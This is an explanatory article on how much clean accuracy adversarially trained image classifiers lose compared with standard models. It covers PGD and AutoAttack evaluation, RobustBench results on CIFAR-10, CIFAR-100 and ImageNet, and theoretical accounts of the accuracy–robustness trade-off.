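# The clean-accuracy cost of adversarial training and attempts to reduce it

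## How is the clean-accuracy cost of adversarial training measured?

Adversarial training makes classifiers, mostly image classifiers, harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each image slightly, in whatever way most damages the model's prediction, and the model learns to give the correct label anyway. Most of the defences that have held up under serious attack are variants of this method. However, the trained model usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images than a model trained in the ordinary way. The measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on the model chosen for comparison. For one leading model, reasonable choices of comparison model give figures that differ by a factor of five.

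### Adversarial examples and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The best-known picture of one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and is reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). They took a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and shifted its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. No human viewer would notice the change, but the network GoogLeNet labelled the altered image a gibbon.

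The attack needs one calculation. A network's loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on image $x$ with true label $y$. Its gradient with respect to the image tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value makes the loss grow. The attacker moves every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

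Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have average magnitude m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though no value moves by more than ε. For a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, the score shifts by almost 1 when m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero because the increases and decreases it causes in the score cancel on average, so a model can tolerate noise well and still fail against an attacker.

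Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. They asked instead for parameters that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

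Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels, δ is the change to the image, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximisation finds the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the usual approach is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a small version of the one-step attack and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the permitted set:

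$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The symbol Π stands for that pulling back, called projection, and α is the step size. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8, and they took seven steps of size 2. A value of 120 in the original image can therefore range from 112 to 128. PGD starts from a random point in that range, say 127. If the gradient there is positive, the step raises the value to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. PGD does this for all 3,072 values in the image at once, raising some and lowering others. After the seventh step, the training algorithm updates the network's weights using the altered image and the original label.

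### Budgets, datasets and the standard attack

A norm and a budget define which changes are small enough to belong to $\mathcal{S}$. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1) lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On a CIFAR image, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker shift every value by only about 2.3 levels, or a single value by 127 levels if the rest stay fixed. Each of these budgets therefore allows some changes that the other forbids, and a robust accuracy means little without both the norm and the budget.

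Most of the research uses three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as "frog" and "truck". CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual perturbation limits are ℓ∞ 8/255 on both CIFAR datasets, ℓ2 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ 4/255 on ImageNet.

Researchers chose these budgets so that the true label should survive any permitted change, but this holds only approximately. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 and estimated from a small sample that roughly a tenth no longer fitted their original label. If so, 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target, since even a perfect observer would not reach it.

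Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under *every* permitted change, and checking every change takes too much computation for networks of useful size. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because every failure the attack finds is real, but a better attack might find more.

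PGD can leave that bound very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this partly to the fixed step size and partly to the loss. PGD normally maximizes the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient contains the factor $(p_y - 1)$ on the correct class and $p_i$ on each other class, where the p's are the model's predicted probabilities. If the model is extremely confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so the gradient rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying a model's raw output scores (logits) by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. For one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy, accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss but 41.16% under an attack with a different loss.

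That different loss is the difference of logits ratio. Take an image that the model still classifies correctly, and call its three largest logits a, b and c, in falling order. The loss is then

$$-\frac{a-b}{a-c},$$

which rises to zero as the runner-up class draws level with the correct one. Any constant that multiplies all the logits cancels out of the fraction. Croce and Hein built two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one climbing the cross-entropy loss and one climbing a variant of this ratio aimed at particular wrong classes. They added FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the answer, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and works by random search. The four together make up AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if it survives all of them, and the user has nothing to tune.

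They then ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The drop was fairly small for plain adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group went from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

AutoAttack became the entry test for RobustBench, the public leaderboard that most of the field's headline numbers come from. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excludes defences that mainly make attacks malfunction. A model must have usable gradients, give the same output each time it sees the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. The maintainers test submitted models themselves and attach a warning when Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points, since an attack that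 doesn't use gradients should not outperform those that do. This happened with a model whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and rerunning Square Attack with more random starts lowered it to 7.40%.

The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy, which outside researchers can lower. One entry with 93.73% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack alone, and 64.20% when the evaluation also includes attacks transferred from a related model.

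### The gap and its reference model

The clean-accuracy gap is a subtraction:

$$\text{gap} = (\text{clean accuracy of a standard reference}) - (\text{clean accuracy of the adversarially trained model}).$$

Every paper on robustness reports the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained model. Bunzel (2026) compares 186 RobustBench models with standardly trained ones in *VanillaBench* and points out that papers often omit the clean accuracy of a standardly trained model. There are several candidates for this baseline.

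The top model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, a WideResNet-94-16 (WRN-94-16) from Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. A WideResNet is a convolutional network, and the numbers in its name give its depth and width multiplier. RobustBench includes one model with standard training as a reference, a WRN-28-10. Bunzel adds two more references. One is a WRN-40-8, which stands in for larger WideResNets that have no published standard accuracy. The other is the best CIFAR-10 result on Papers with Code, a public collection of benchmark scores.

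| Standard reference | Clean accuracy | Gap to the WRN-94-16 | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 on RobustBench | 94.78% | 1.10 points | How far is the robust model behind an ordinary network on the same leaderboard? |
| WRN-40-8 | 95.34% | 1.66 points | Roughly what does the training method cost within this family of networks? |
| Best published model | 99.50% | 5.82 points | What does a user give up who could have deployed any classifier? |

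The 5.82-point gap matters to someone choosing a model for a product, who does not care why the robust model is less accurate. But it overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the models at the top of standard leaderboards often have quite different architectures and training data. The two smaller figures are closer to the effect of the training method but are also flawed. The WRN-40-8 is closer in depth to the WRN-94-16 than the WRN-28-10 is, but it is only half as wide as the WRN-94-16. Nobody has published the accuracy of a WRN-94-16 with standard training.

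Even if the standard and robust models had exactly the same architecture, their training recipes could still differ in such things as learning-rate schedule, image augmentation and length of training. These differences can affect the measured gap. The WRN-28-10, for example, has 94.78% clean accuracy on RobustBench but 96.0% in Bunzel's table of architecture-matched references. Using the higher figure raises the gap for the same robust WRN-94-16 from 1.10 to 2.32 points.

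Training data is another confound, and it probably makes the gap look smaller. The WRN-94-16 was trained on 300 million synthetic images, while the standard WideResNets were trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 training set. If extra images also help standard training, a WRN-94-16 given standard training on the same data would score higher than any of the WideResNets in the table, and the gap would widen by an unknown amount.

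The ideal reference model therefore has the same architecture, data and training recipe as the robust model, but is trained without the attack. Such pairs exist for smaller models. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy when trained on natural images and 87.3% when trained against PGD, a gap of 7.9 points. A later group using similar settings got 95.0% and 87.3%. This close agreement is reassuring, since the test set has its own noise. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 94% has a standard error of about 0.24 points, so a difference of 0.1 points between two models deserves little weight.

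### Why clean accuracy needs robust accuracy beside it

A model can have a small clean-accuracy gap without being robust. Standard training has a gap of zero, and RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 0.0%. This matters in practice because several published defences came close to the same result while appearing to be robust.

Earlier researchers had noticed that in adversarially trained networks, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, viewed as a picture, looks somewhat like the image itself. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) tested whether training for that resemblance directly would make a network robust. The method used a second network trained to distinguish the gradients from real images. The leaderboard lists the resulting model's clean accuracy as 93.79%, which is 0.99 points below the standard WRN-28-10's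 but higher than the WRN-94-16's.

Chan and colleagues reported 15.5% robust accuracy for their new model under a 20-step PGD attack. Accuracy was 50.0% after five steps and 27.6% after ten, so it was still falling when the attack stopped, a sign that 15.5% might be too high. For their PGD-trained comparison model, the last ten steps lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Under AutoAttack, the new model's robust accuracy was 0.26%. Croce and Hein's separate results for each attack on this model also show why AutoAttack uses four. Measured with FAB alone, robust accuracy would have been 58.13%, and with Square Attack alone, 71.43%.

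ClusTR, introduced in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2020), had an even larger drop in measured robustness. It trains a network to group images of the same class into tight clusters and classifies a new image by the nearest clusters. Combined with a one-step form of adversarial training that takes little compute, it reached 91.03% clean accuracy and 74.04% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. TRADES, an established variant of adversarial training, had 84.92% and 56.43%, so ClusTR appeared well ahead on both measures. Alfarra and colleagues also designed an attack against their own training loss, which lowered ClusTR's robust accuracy to 66.52%, and they declined to claim robustness beyond PGD. RobustBench lists robust accuracy of 0.00% for ClusTR and 53.08% for TRADES.

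These two are extreme, but the pattern was general at the time. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. Six had clean accuracy above 90%, and each of those lost between 15 and 40 points of its reported robust accuracy. Sixteen had clean accuracy below 89%, and fifteen of those lost less than six points. In 2020, unusually high clean accuracy in a supposedly robust model was good evidence that the evaluation had failed. The WRN-94-16 shows that this is no longer true, but the 2020 results are a reason to distrust any claim of a smaller gap that rests on PGD alone.

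A method can also shrink the gap by giving up robust accuracy, even when the evaluation is sound. Most training methods have a setting that trades one accuracy against the other. The simplest is the training budget. A model trained against weaker attacks usually keeps more clean accuracy but is less robust. Varying the setting traces out a trade-off curve, and moving along that curve requires no new method. RobustBench lists *Sensible adversarial learning* with 91.51% clean and 34.22% robust accuracy. The model from Mądry's group, also a WRN-34-10, has 87.14% and 44.04%. The first is 4.37 points better on clean images and 9.82 points worse under attack. These figures are not enough to tell whether the newer method achieved anything that a smaller training budget would not have.

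Showing that a new method reduces the clean-accuracy cost of adversarial training requires comparing it with a baseline method at equal robustness. Let C(r) be the highest clean accuracy the baseline method reaches when tuned to robust accuracy r. A new method with clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r reduces the cost only if c > C(r). A method that beats a particular baseline model on both accuracies has improved on that model, but if it gains on one and loses on the other, the curve C(r) is needed to show an improvement.

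On RobustBench, the WRN-28-10 model from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* has 87.50% clean accuracy and 63.38% robust accuracy, while the one from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* has 93.69% and 63.89%. The second model's clean accuracy is 6.19 points higher and it is slightly more robust, which would not be expected from simply trading robustness for clean accuracy in the first model. However, the two papers used different sets of synthetic images, so these results don't show whether the training method or the data caused the difference. A fair test of a method keeps the architecture, data and budget fixed and checks for higher clean accuracy at equal robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack or, where AutoAttack is unreliable, a stronger attack built for that defence.

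## How large is the cost on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet?

The average published robust model has about 8 percentage points lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than a standard network of the same architecture. The gap is about 14 points on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet. These averages cover models from 2018 to 2024, and later models usually lose less. The most robust CIFAR-10 network is now only 1 to 2.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary WideResNets.

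### The first measurements

Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On MNIST, their network had 99.2% clean accuracy after standard training and 98.8% after adversarial training, a drop of 0.4 points. The adversarially trained network still classified 89.3% of the test images correctly under their strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 7.9 points, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 45.8%, about half of the 89.3% on MNIST.

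On ImageNet, the cost at first appeared to be less than one percentage point. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on batches that were half clean images and half images altered by a one-step attack. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, and in a slightly deeper network from 78.7% to 78.1%. Under one-step attacks, the adversarially trained network classified about 74% of images correctly, compared with about 30% for the standard network.

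Kurakin and colleagues also tested a multi-step attack, which repeatedly pushed each image towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. At a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network classified 3.0% of the images correctly and the standard one 1.8%. The adversarial training, which had lowered clean accuracy by less than a point, therefore protected the network against one-step attacks and almost nothing else. When they trained on multi-step attacks instead, clean accuracy fell significantly and the network still did not become robust.

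Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, got multi-step adversarial training to converge on ImageNet, using 53 GPUs for about six days. Their main method penalized differences between the network's logits for an image and for its attacked version. Clean accuracy was about 72%, some six points below the standard Inception v3 of Kurakin and colleagues, and the reported accuracy under attack was 27.9% at a budget of 16/255. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, then ran a stronger attack on a model from the published code and cut its accuracy to 0.6%. Six points is therefore no more usable than the earlier 0.8 as an estimate of the clean accuracy lost by making a model robust on ImageNet.

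Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) provided a better-supported figure at the end of that year in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a ResNet-152 against a 30-step PGD attack with a budget of 16/255, which took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs. Its clean accuracy was 62.32%, 16.6 points below the 78.91% that the same network reached with standard training. This time the robustness was substantial, as the network kept 39.2% accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack that had nearly stopped improving by the end.

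Xie and colleagues also added "denoising blocks", layers that average each internal feature with similar features elsewhere in the image. These raised the adversarially trained network to 65.30% clean accuracy and 42.6% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack. The blocks made no significant difference in standard training, so the clean-accuracy gap shrank to 13.8 points. Three standard training runs of the ResNet-152 differed by less than 0.1 points, which suggests that the three-point gain is not due to chance, although adversarial runs may vary more.

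All of these attacks by Xie and colleagues were targeted, so the attacker had to make the model predict a particular wrong class, chosen at random. This is harder than causing any error, which may only require the model to mistake one breed of dog for a similar one. The robust accuracies are therefore not comparable with those from today's standard ImageNet test, which counts any error and uses a budget of 4/255.

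For that test, the model list that Croce and colleagues publish with RobustBench includes a standard ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy and three adversarially trained ones. A 2020 model trained with a method built for speed has 55.62% clean and 26.24% robust accuracy, so its clean accuracy is 20.9 points below the standard model's. A 2019 model has 62.56% and 29.22%, a gap of 14.0 points, and another 2020 model has 64.02% and 34.96%, a gap of 12.5 points. The most robust of the three also has the smallest gap, so the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training varies even when the dataset, architecture and perturbation budget are fixed.

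### The leading models from 2018 to 2024

The RobustBench leaderboard can be used to track the drop in clean accuracy over several years under one attack. The table gives the most robust model published by the end of each year, taken from RobustBench's separate lists for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

| Year | CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞ 8/255) | CIFAR-100 (ℓ∞ 8/255) | ImageNet (ℓ∞ 4/255) |
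|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14 / 44.04, WRN-34-10 | no entry | no entry |
| 2019 | 89.69 / 59.53, WRN-28-10 | 59.23 / 28.42, WRN-28-10 | 62.56 / 29.22, ResNet-50 |
| 2020 | 91.10 / 65.87, WRN-70-16 | 69.15 / 36.88, WRN-70-16 | 68.46 / 38.14, WideResNet-50-2 |
| 2021 | 92.23 / 66.56, WRN-70-16 | same | same |
| 2022 | same | same | 73.76 / 47.60, XCiT-L12 |
| 2023 | 93.27 / 71.07, modified WRN-70-16 | 75.22 / 42.66, WRN-70-16 | 78.62 / 59.68, Swin-L |
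| 2024 | 93.68 / 73.71, WRN-94-16 | same | same |

Every new leader in the table improved on the previous one in both clean accuracy and robustness. But most of them also had more data, a larger network or both, so the table does not isolate progress in training methods.

On CIFAR-10, every model to top the leaderboard after 2018 trained on extra images, real or synthetic. The most robust entry trained without them is a WRN-34-20 from 2024, with 86.10% clean and 58.09% robust accuracy. It is 14 points more robust than the 2018 model from Mądry's group but a point less accurate on clean images. A WRN-34-10 from 2022 balances the two better, with 88.71% clean and 57.81% robust accuracy. With only the original 50,000 training images, six years of work greatly improved robust accuracy but changed clean accuracy by only a point or two.

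Part of the 16-point rise in clean accuracy on ImageNet would have happened without any progress on robustness, because the architecture also changed. XCiT-L12 and Swin-L are vision transformers, and newer architectures are more accurate than a ResNet-50 under standard training too.

Better training recipes account for another part. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained ConvNeXt-T, a small modern convolutional network, from random weights with simple image augmentation, and got 64.0% clean and 37.1% robust accuracy. They then started from a network trained the standard way, used heavier augmentation and trained for 300 epochs instead of 50. Clean accuracy rose to 72.4% and robust accuracy to 48.6%, with the same architecture and the same ImageNet images. Early measurements on ImageNet were probably too pessimistic because researchers were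 still learning how to train such models.

The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so later work may have changed these figures. The ImageNet list also omits AdvXL, which scaled up models and data together. Small differences at the top of that list mean little because the scores come from only 5,000 images, so a robust accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The two leading Swin-L models are 0.12 points apart.

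The table omits MeanSparse, the most striking apparent advance of 2024, because its lead disappeared under a stronger attack. This operator, from Amini and colleagues, is added to a robust network after training and suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their mean. On the WRN-94-16, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.68% to 93.60%.

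RobustBench also lists the result of an attack adapted to the operator by using a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. Under this attack, robust accuracy was 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. The same happened in the other two cases for which RobustBench names the original network. On a modified WRN-70-16 for CIFAR-10, MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack lowered it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy appeared to rise from 42.67% to 44.78%, but it was only 42.25% under the adapted attack. These results give no reason to think that MeanSparse makes a network more robust.

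### The average gap in VanillaBench

The leading models show the best case. To estimate the typical case, Bunzel averaged the gaps of the 186 models on each benchmark, using several standard references. Three come from Papers with Code: the best model, the median model and the median of the top ten. Bunzel calculated each of these both with and without entries flagged as using extra training data. The other references are the best standard model at the time the robust model came out and a standard network with the same or a similar architecture.

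The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points, with the Papers with Code figures taken over all entries.

| | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ | ImageNet ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 87.49% | 91.79% | 66.61% | 73.12% |
| Mean robust accuracy | 53.44% | 76.36% | 32.12% | 46.69% |
| Gap to best model | 12.01 | 7.71 | 29.47 | 17.88 |
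| Gap to top-ten median | 11.79 | 7.50 | 27.19 | 16.73 |
| Gap to median model | 11.41 | 7.11 | 24.34 | 9.48 |
| Gap to best model of the same year | 11.92 | 7.70 | 29.40 | 17.76 |
| Gap to matched architecture | 7.59 | 3.50 | 17.47 | 8.52 |
| Same, exact matches only | 7.92 (41 models) | 4.04 (9) | 13.96 (10) | 8.52 (30) |

Using the best model of the same year changes almost nothing, because standard accuracy on these benchmarks peaked early. The best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was already 99.37% in 2019, and it reached 99.50% in 2020 and stayed there. On ImageNet it rose from 87.54% in 2019 to 91.00% in 2022.

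The ten most robust models on each track have a smaller clean-accuracy gap than the average model. Their mean gap to the best standard model is 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm, 5.70 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2, 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 figure understates the cost of adversarial training, because three of those ten entries are combined systems such as MixedNUTS, which pairs a robust network with an accurate non-robust one. Without these three, the mean clean accuracy drops from 74.87% to 71.46%, and the gap grows to 24.6 points.

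Bunzel's yearly means also show improvement, though not every year. On CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞), mean clean accuracy was 87.14% in 2018 (from one model), 86.99% in 2019, 84.56% in 2020, 88.39% in 2021, 87.50% in 2022, 93.16% in 2023 and 91.42% in 2024. On ImageNet, it was 62.56% in 2019, 60.25% in 2020, 72.64% in 2022, 75.88% in 2023 and 77.35% in 2024. The 2020 dip on CIFAR-10 is largely due to one of that year's 25 models, a five-layer network with 44.73% clean accuracy, built so that its robustness could be proved mathematically. Without it, the mean is 86.22%.

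### How far the averages can be trusted

The CIFAR-10 average includes weak and broken defences, such as ClusTR. Twelve of the 98 models have less than 40% robust accuracy, and five of those have less than 10%. Dropping all twelve raises mean clean accuracy only from 87.49% to about 87.9%, since some of them are unusually accurate on clean images and others unusually inaccurate. Mean robust accuracy rises more, from 53.4% to about 57.8%. The averages over all 98 models therefore understate how much robustness models typically gain in exchange for lost clean accuracy.

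Bunzel's ImageNet average includes the standard ResNet-50, which is not robust. The average, 73.12%, is exactly the mean clean accuracy of the 30 ImageNet models listed by Croce and colleagues, which are 29 robust models and the ResNet-50. Removing the ResNet-50 raises the mean gap to matched architectures from 8.52 to about 8.8 points.

It also explains why Bunzel found two robust models that were more accurate than their matched standard networks. Neither result shows that adversarial training can avoid a loss of clean accuracy. The ImageNet model, ahead by 0.39 points, is almost certainly the standard ResNet-50, compared with a slightly lower published accuracy for the same architecture. The CIFAR-10 model, ahead by 0.40 points with the ℓ2 norm, is a WRN-70-16 trained with extra data and compared with the smaller WRN-40-8.

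Of the 184 models with an architecture match, 94 have only an approximate one, like that WRN-40-8. This does little harm on CIFAR-10, where the mean gaps for exact matches are only 0.3 to 0.5 points larger, but it causes a serious error on CIFAR-100. Bunzel puts the MeanSparse WRN-70-16, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points behind its reference. That implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, which is the accuracy of a WRN-40-8 on *CIFAR-10*. The largest gap on the track, 34.48 points for another WRN-70-16, is consistent with the same error. The MeanSparse model is only 5.6 points behind the study's usual CIFAR-100 reference, a WRN-28-10 with 80.75%. The 17.47-point average is therefore too high, and the 13.96-point average for exact matches is a safer estimate, though it is based on ten models.

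The references labelled "no extra data" are doubtful too. On every track, the best of them is also the best model overall. For ImageNet that model is CoCa, an image-text foundation model according to its paper's title, so it is unlikely to have learned from ImageNet alone. Bunzel took the label from Papers with Code and warns that it may be unreliable. The 17.88-point gap on ImageNet therefore probably includes the benefit of a huge pretraining dataset, which most of the robust models on the leaderboard lacked.

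Some captions in the study also contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%. The tables are more reliable, since their averages for 2020 and for the top ten match the leaderboard's entries.

### Why CIFAR-100 loses the most points

Differences unrelated to adversarial training account for much of the 29.47-point gap on CIFAR-100. With standard training, the best model has 96.08% accuracy and WRN-28-10 has 80.75%, a difference of about 15 points. The corresponding difference on CIFAR-10 is 3.5 points.

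A fairer comparison uses the same architecture and training method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Two papers on the leaderboard each trained a WRN-28-10 on both datasets: *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) and *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024). Both used 20 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10 and 50 million for CIFAR-100.

| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | Gap | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | Gap |
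|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.0% | – | 80.75% | – |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | 92.44% | 3.6 points | 72.58% | 8.2 points |
| *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler* | 92.16% | 3.8 points | 73.85% | 6.9 points |

The cost on CIFAR-100 is still about twice as large as on CIFAR-10, even with more synthetic data. The gaps on both datasets probably understate the cost, because the standard networks were trained without synthetic images.

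Adversarial training raises the error rate on clean images more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 in percentage points, but less in proportion to the original rate. With the decoupled loss, the error rate goes from 4.0% to 7.8% on CIFAR-10, nearly double, and from 19.3% to 26.2% on CIFAR-100, an increase of about a third.

One possible reason for the larger absolute loss on CIFAR-100 is that its classes are more alike. It has separate classes for maple, oak and willow trees, and a change of 8/255 may be enough to blur the difference between two of these trees, though not between a truck and a frog. A network that must give the same answer throughout that range would then have to ignore details it needs to tell the trees apart.

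The other is a shortage of examples, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000. Among the leaderboard's WRN-70-16 models from 2020, those trained with extra real images had higher clean accuracy than those trained without them, by 8.3 points on CIFAR-100 (69.15% against 60.86%) and 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 (91.10% against 85.29%). The larger gain on CIFAR-100 is only weak evidence that the shortage matters, because a model with 61% accuracy has more room to improve than one with 85%.

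The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, since ImageNet has ten times as many as CIFAR-100 and a smaller average gap. ImageNet also has about 1,280 training images per class, much larger pictures and a perturbation budget half the size, any of which could offset the effect of the extra classes. None of these comparisons varies only the number of classes, only their similarity or only the images per class, so how much each contributes is unknown.

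## Why does adversarial training lower clean accuracy?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the loss of clean accuracy, and more than one may be true. The explanations imply different remedies. If the first one in the table is right, the only remedy is to accept less robustness.

| Explanation | What would close the gap | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness are conflicting goals | Only a smaller perturbation budget | More data, larger networks or better training |
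| There are too few training examples | More data, or a better way to choose among the models that fit the data | A larger network on its own |
| The robust decision boundary is too complex | Larger networks or better optimisation | More data for a network that is too small |
| Some permitted perturbations change what the image shows | An attack restricted to changes that preserve the label | More data or larger networks with the same attack |

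### Conflicting goals

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 numerical features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

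The first feature is strong, matching the label 95% of the time if p = 0.95. The other features are weak, because each is a normal variable whose mean is shifted towards the label by η, which is far less than its standard deviation of 1.

A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but averaging many of them removes most of the noise. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the average of the weak features has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.997% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is much more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

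The averaging classifier is also easy to attack. With an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.08, the attacker can subtract 0.08y from every weak feature. This moves their means from 0.04y to −0.04y, which gives them the distribution they have for the opposite label, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.003%. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.08 cannot flip its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this affects every classifier, however it combines the features. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

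$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The proof uses only two probabilities. Say that the weak features "point to" the class whose distribution they follow. Let α be the probability that the classifier does not predict the class that the strong and weak features both point to. Let β be the probability that it predicts the strong feature's class when the weak features point to the other class.

On clean data, the weak features always point to the true class. The strong feature agrees with them with probability p, and the classifier then errs with probability α. Otherwise the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier errs if it sides with it. This gives

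$$\text{clean error} = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta.$$

After the attack, the weak features always point to the wrong class. The classifier is right if the strong feature is correct and it sides with that feature, or if everything points the wrong way and it rejects the evidence:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le p\beta + (1-p)\alpha.$$

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pβ + p²α/(1 − p). Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this product is at least the bound on robust accuracy. The clean error is at most δ, so robust accuracy is at most pδ/(1 − p), which proves the theorem.

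For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier on this problem makes it rely on the strong feature alone. In the example above, this would lower clean accuracy by five points and raise robust accuracy from almost zero to 95%.

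Neither more data nor a more flexible model can help here, because the bound applies to any classifier, even one built with full knowledge of the distribution. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, describe the bound as a result about linear classifiers, but the proof makes no assumption about the classifier's form. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) contains a related theorem for data from two overlapping normal distributions. In that setting, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

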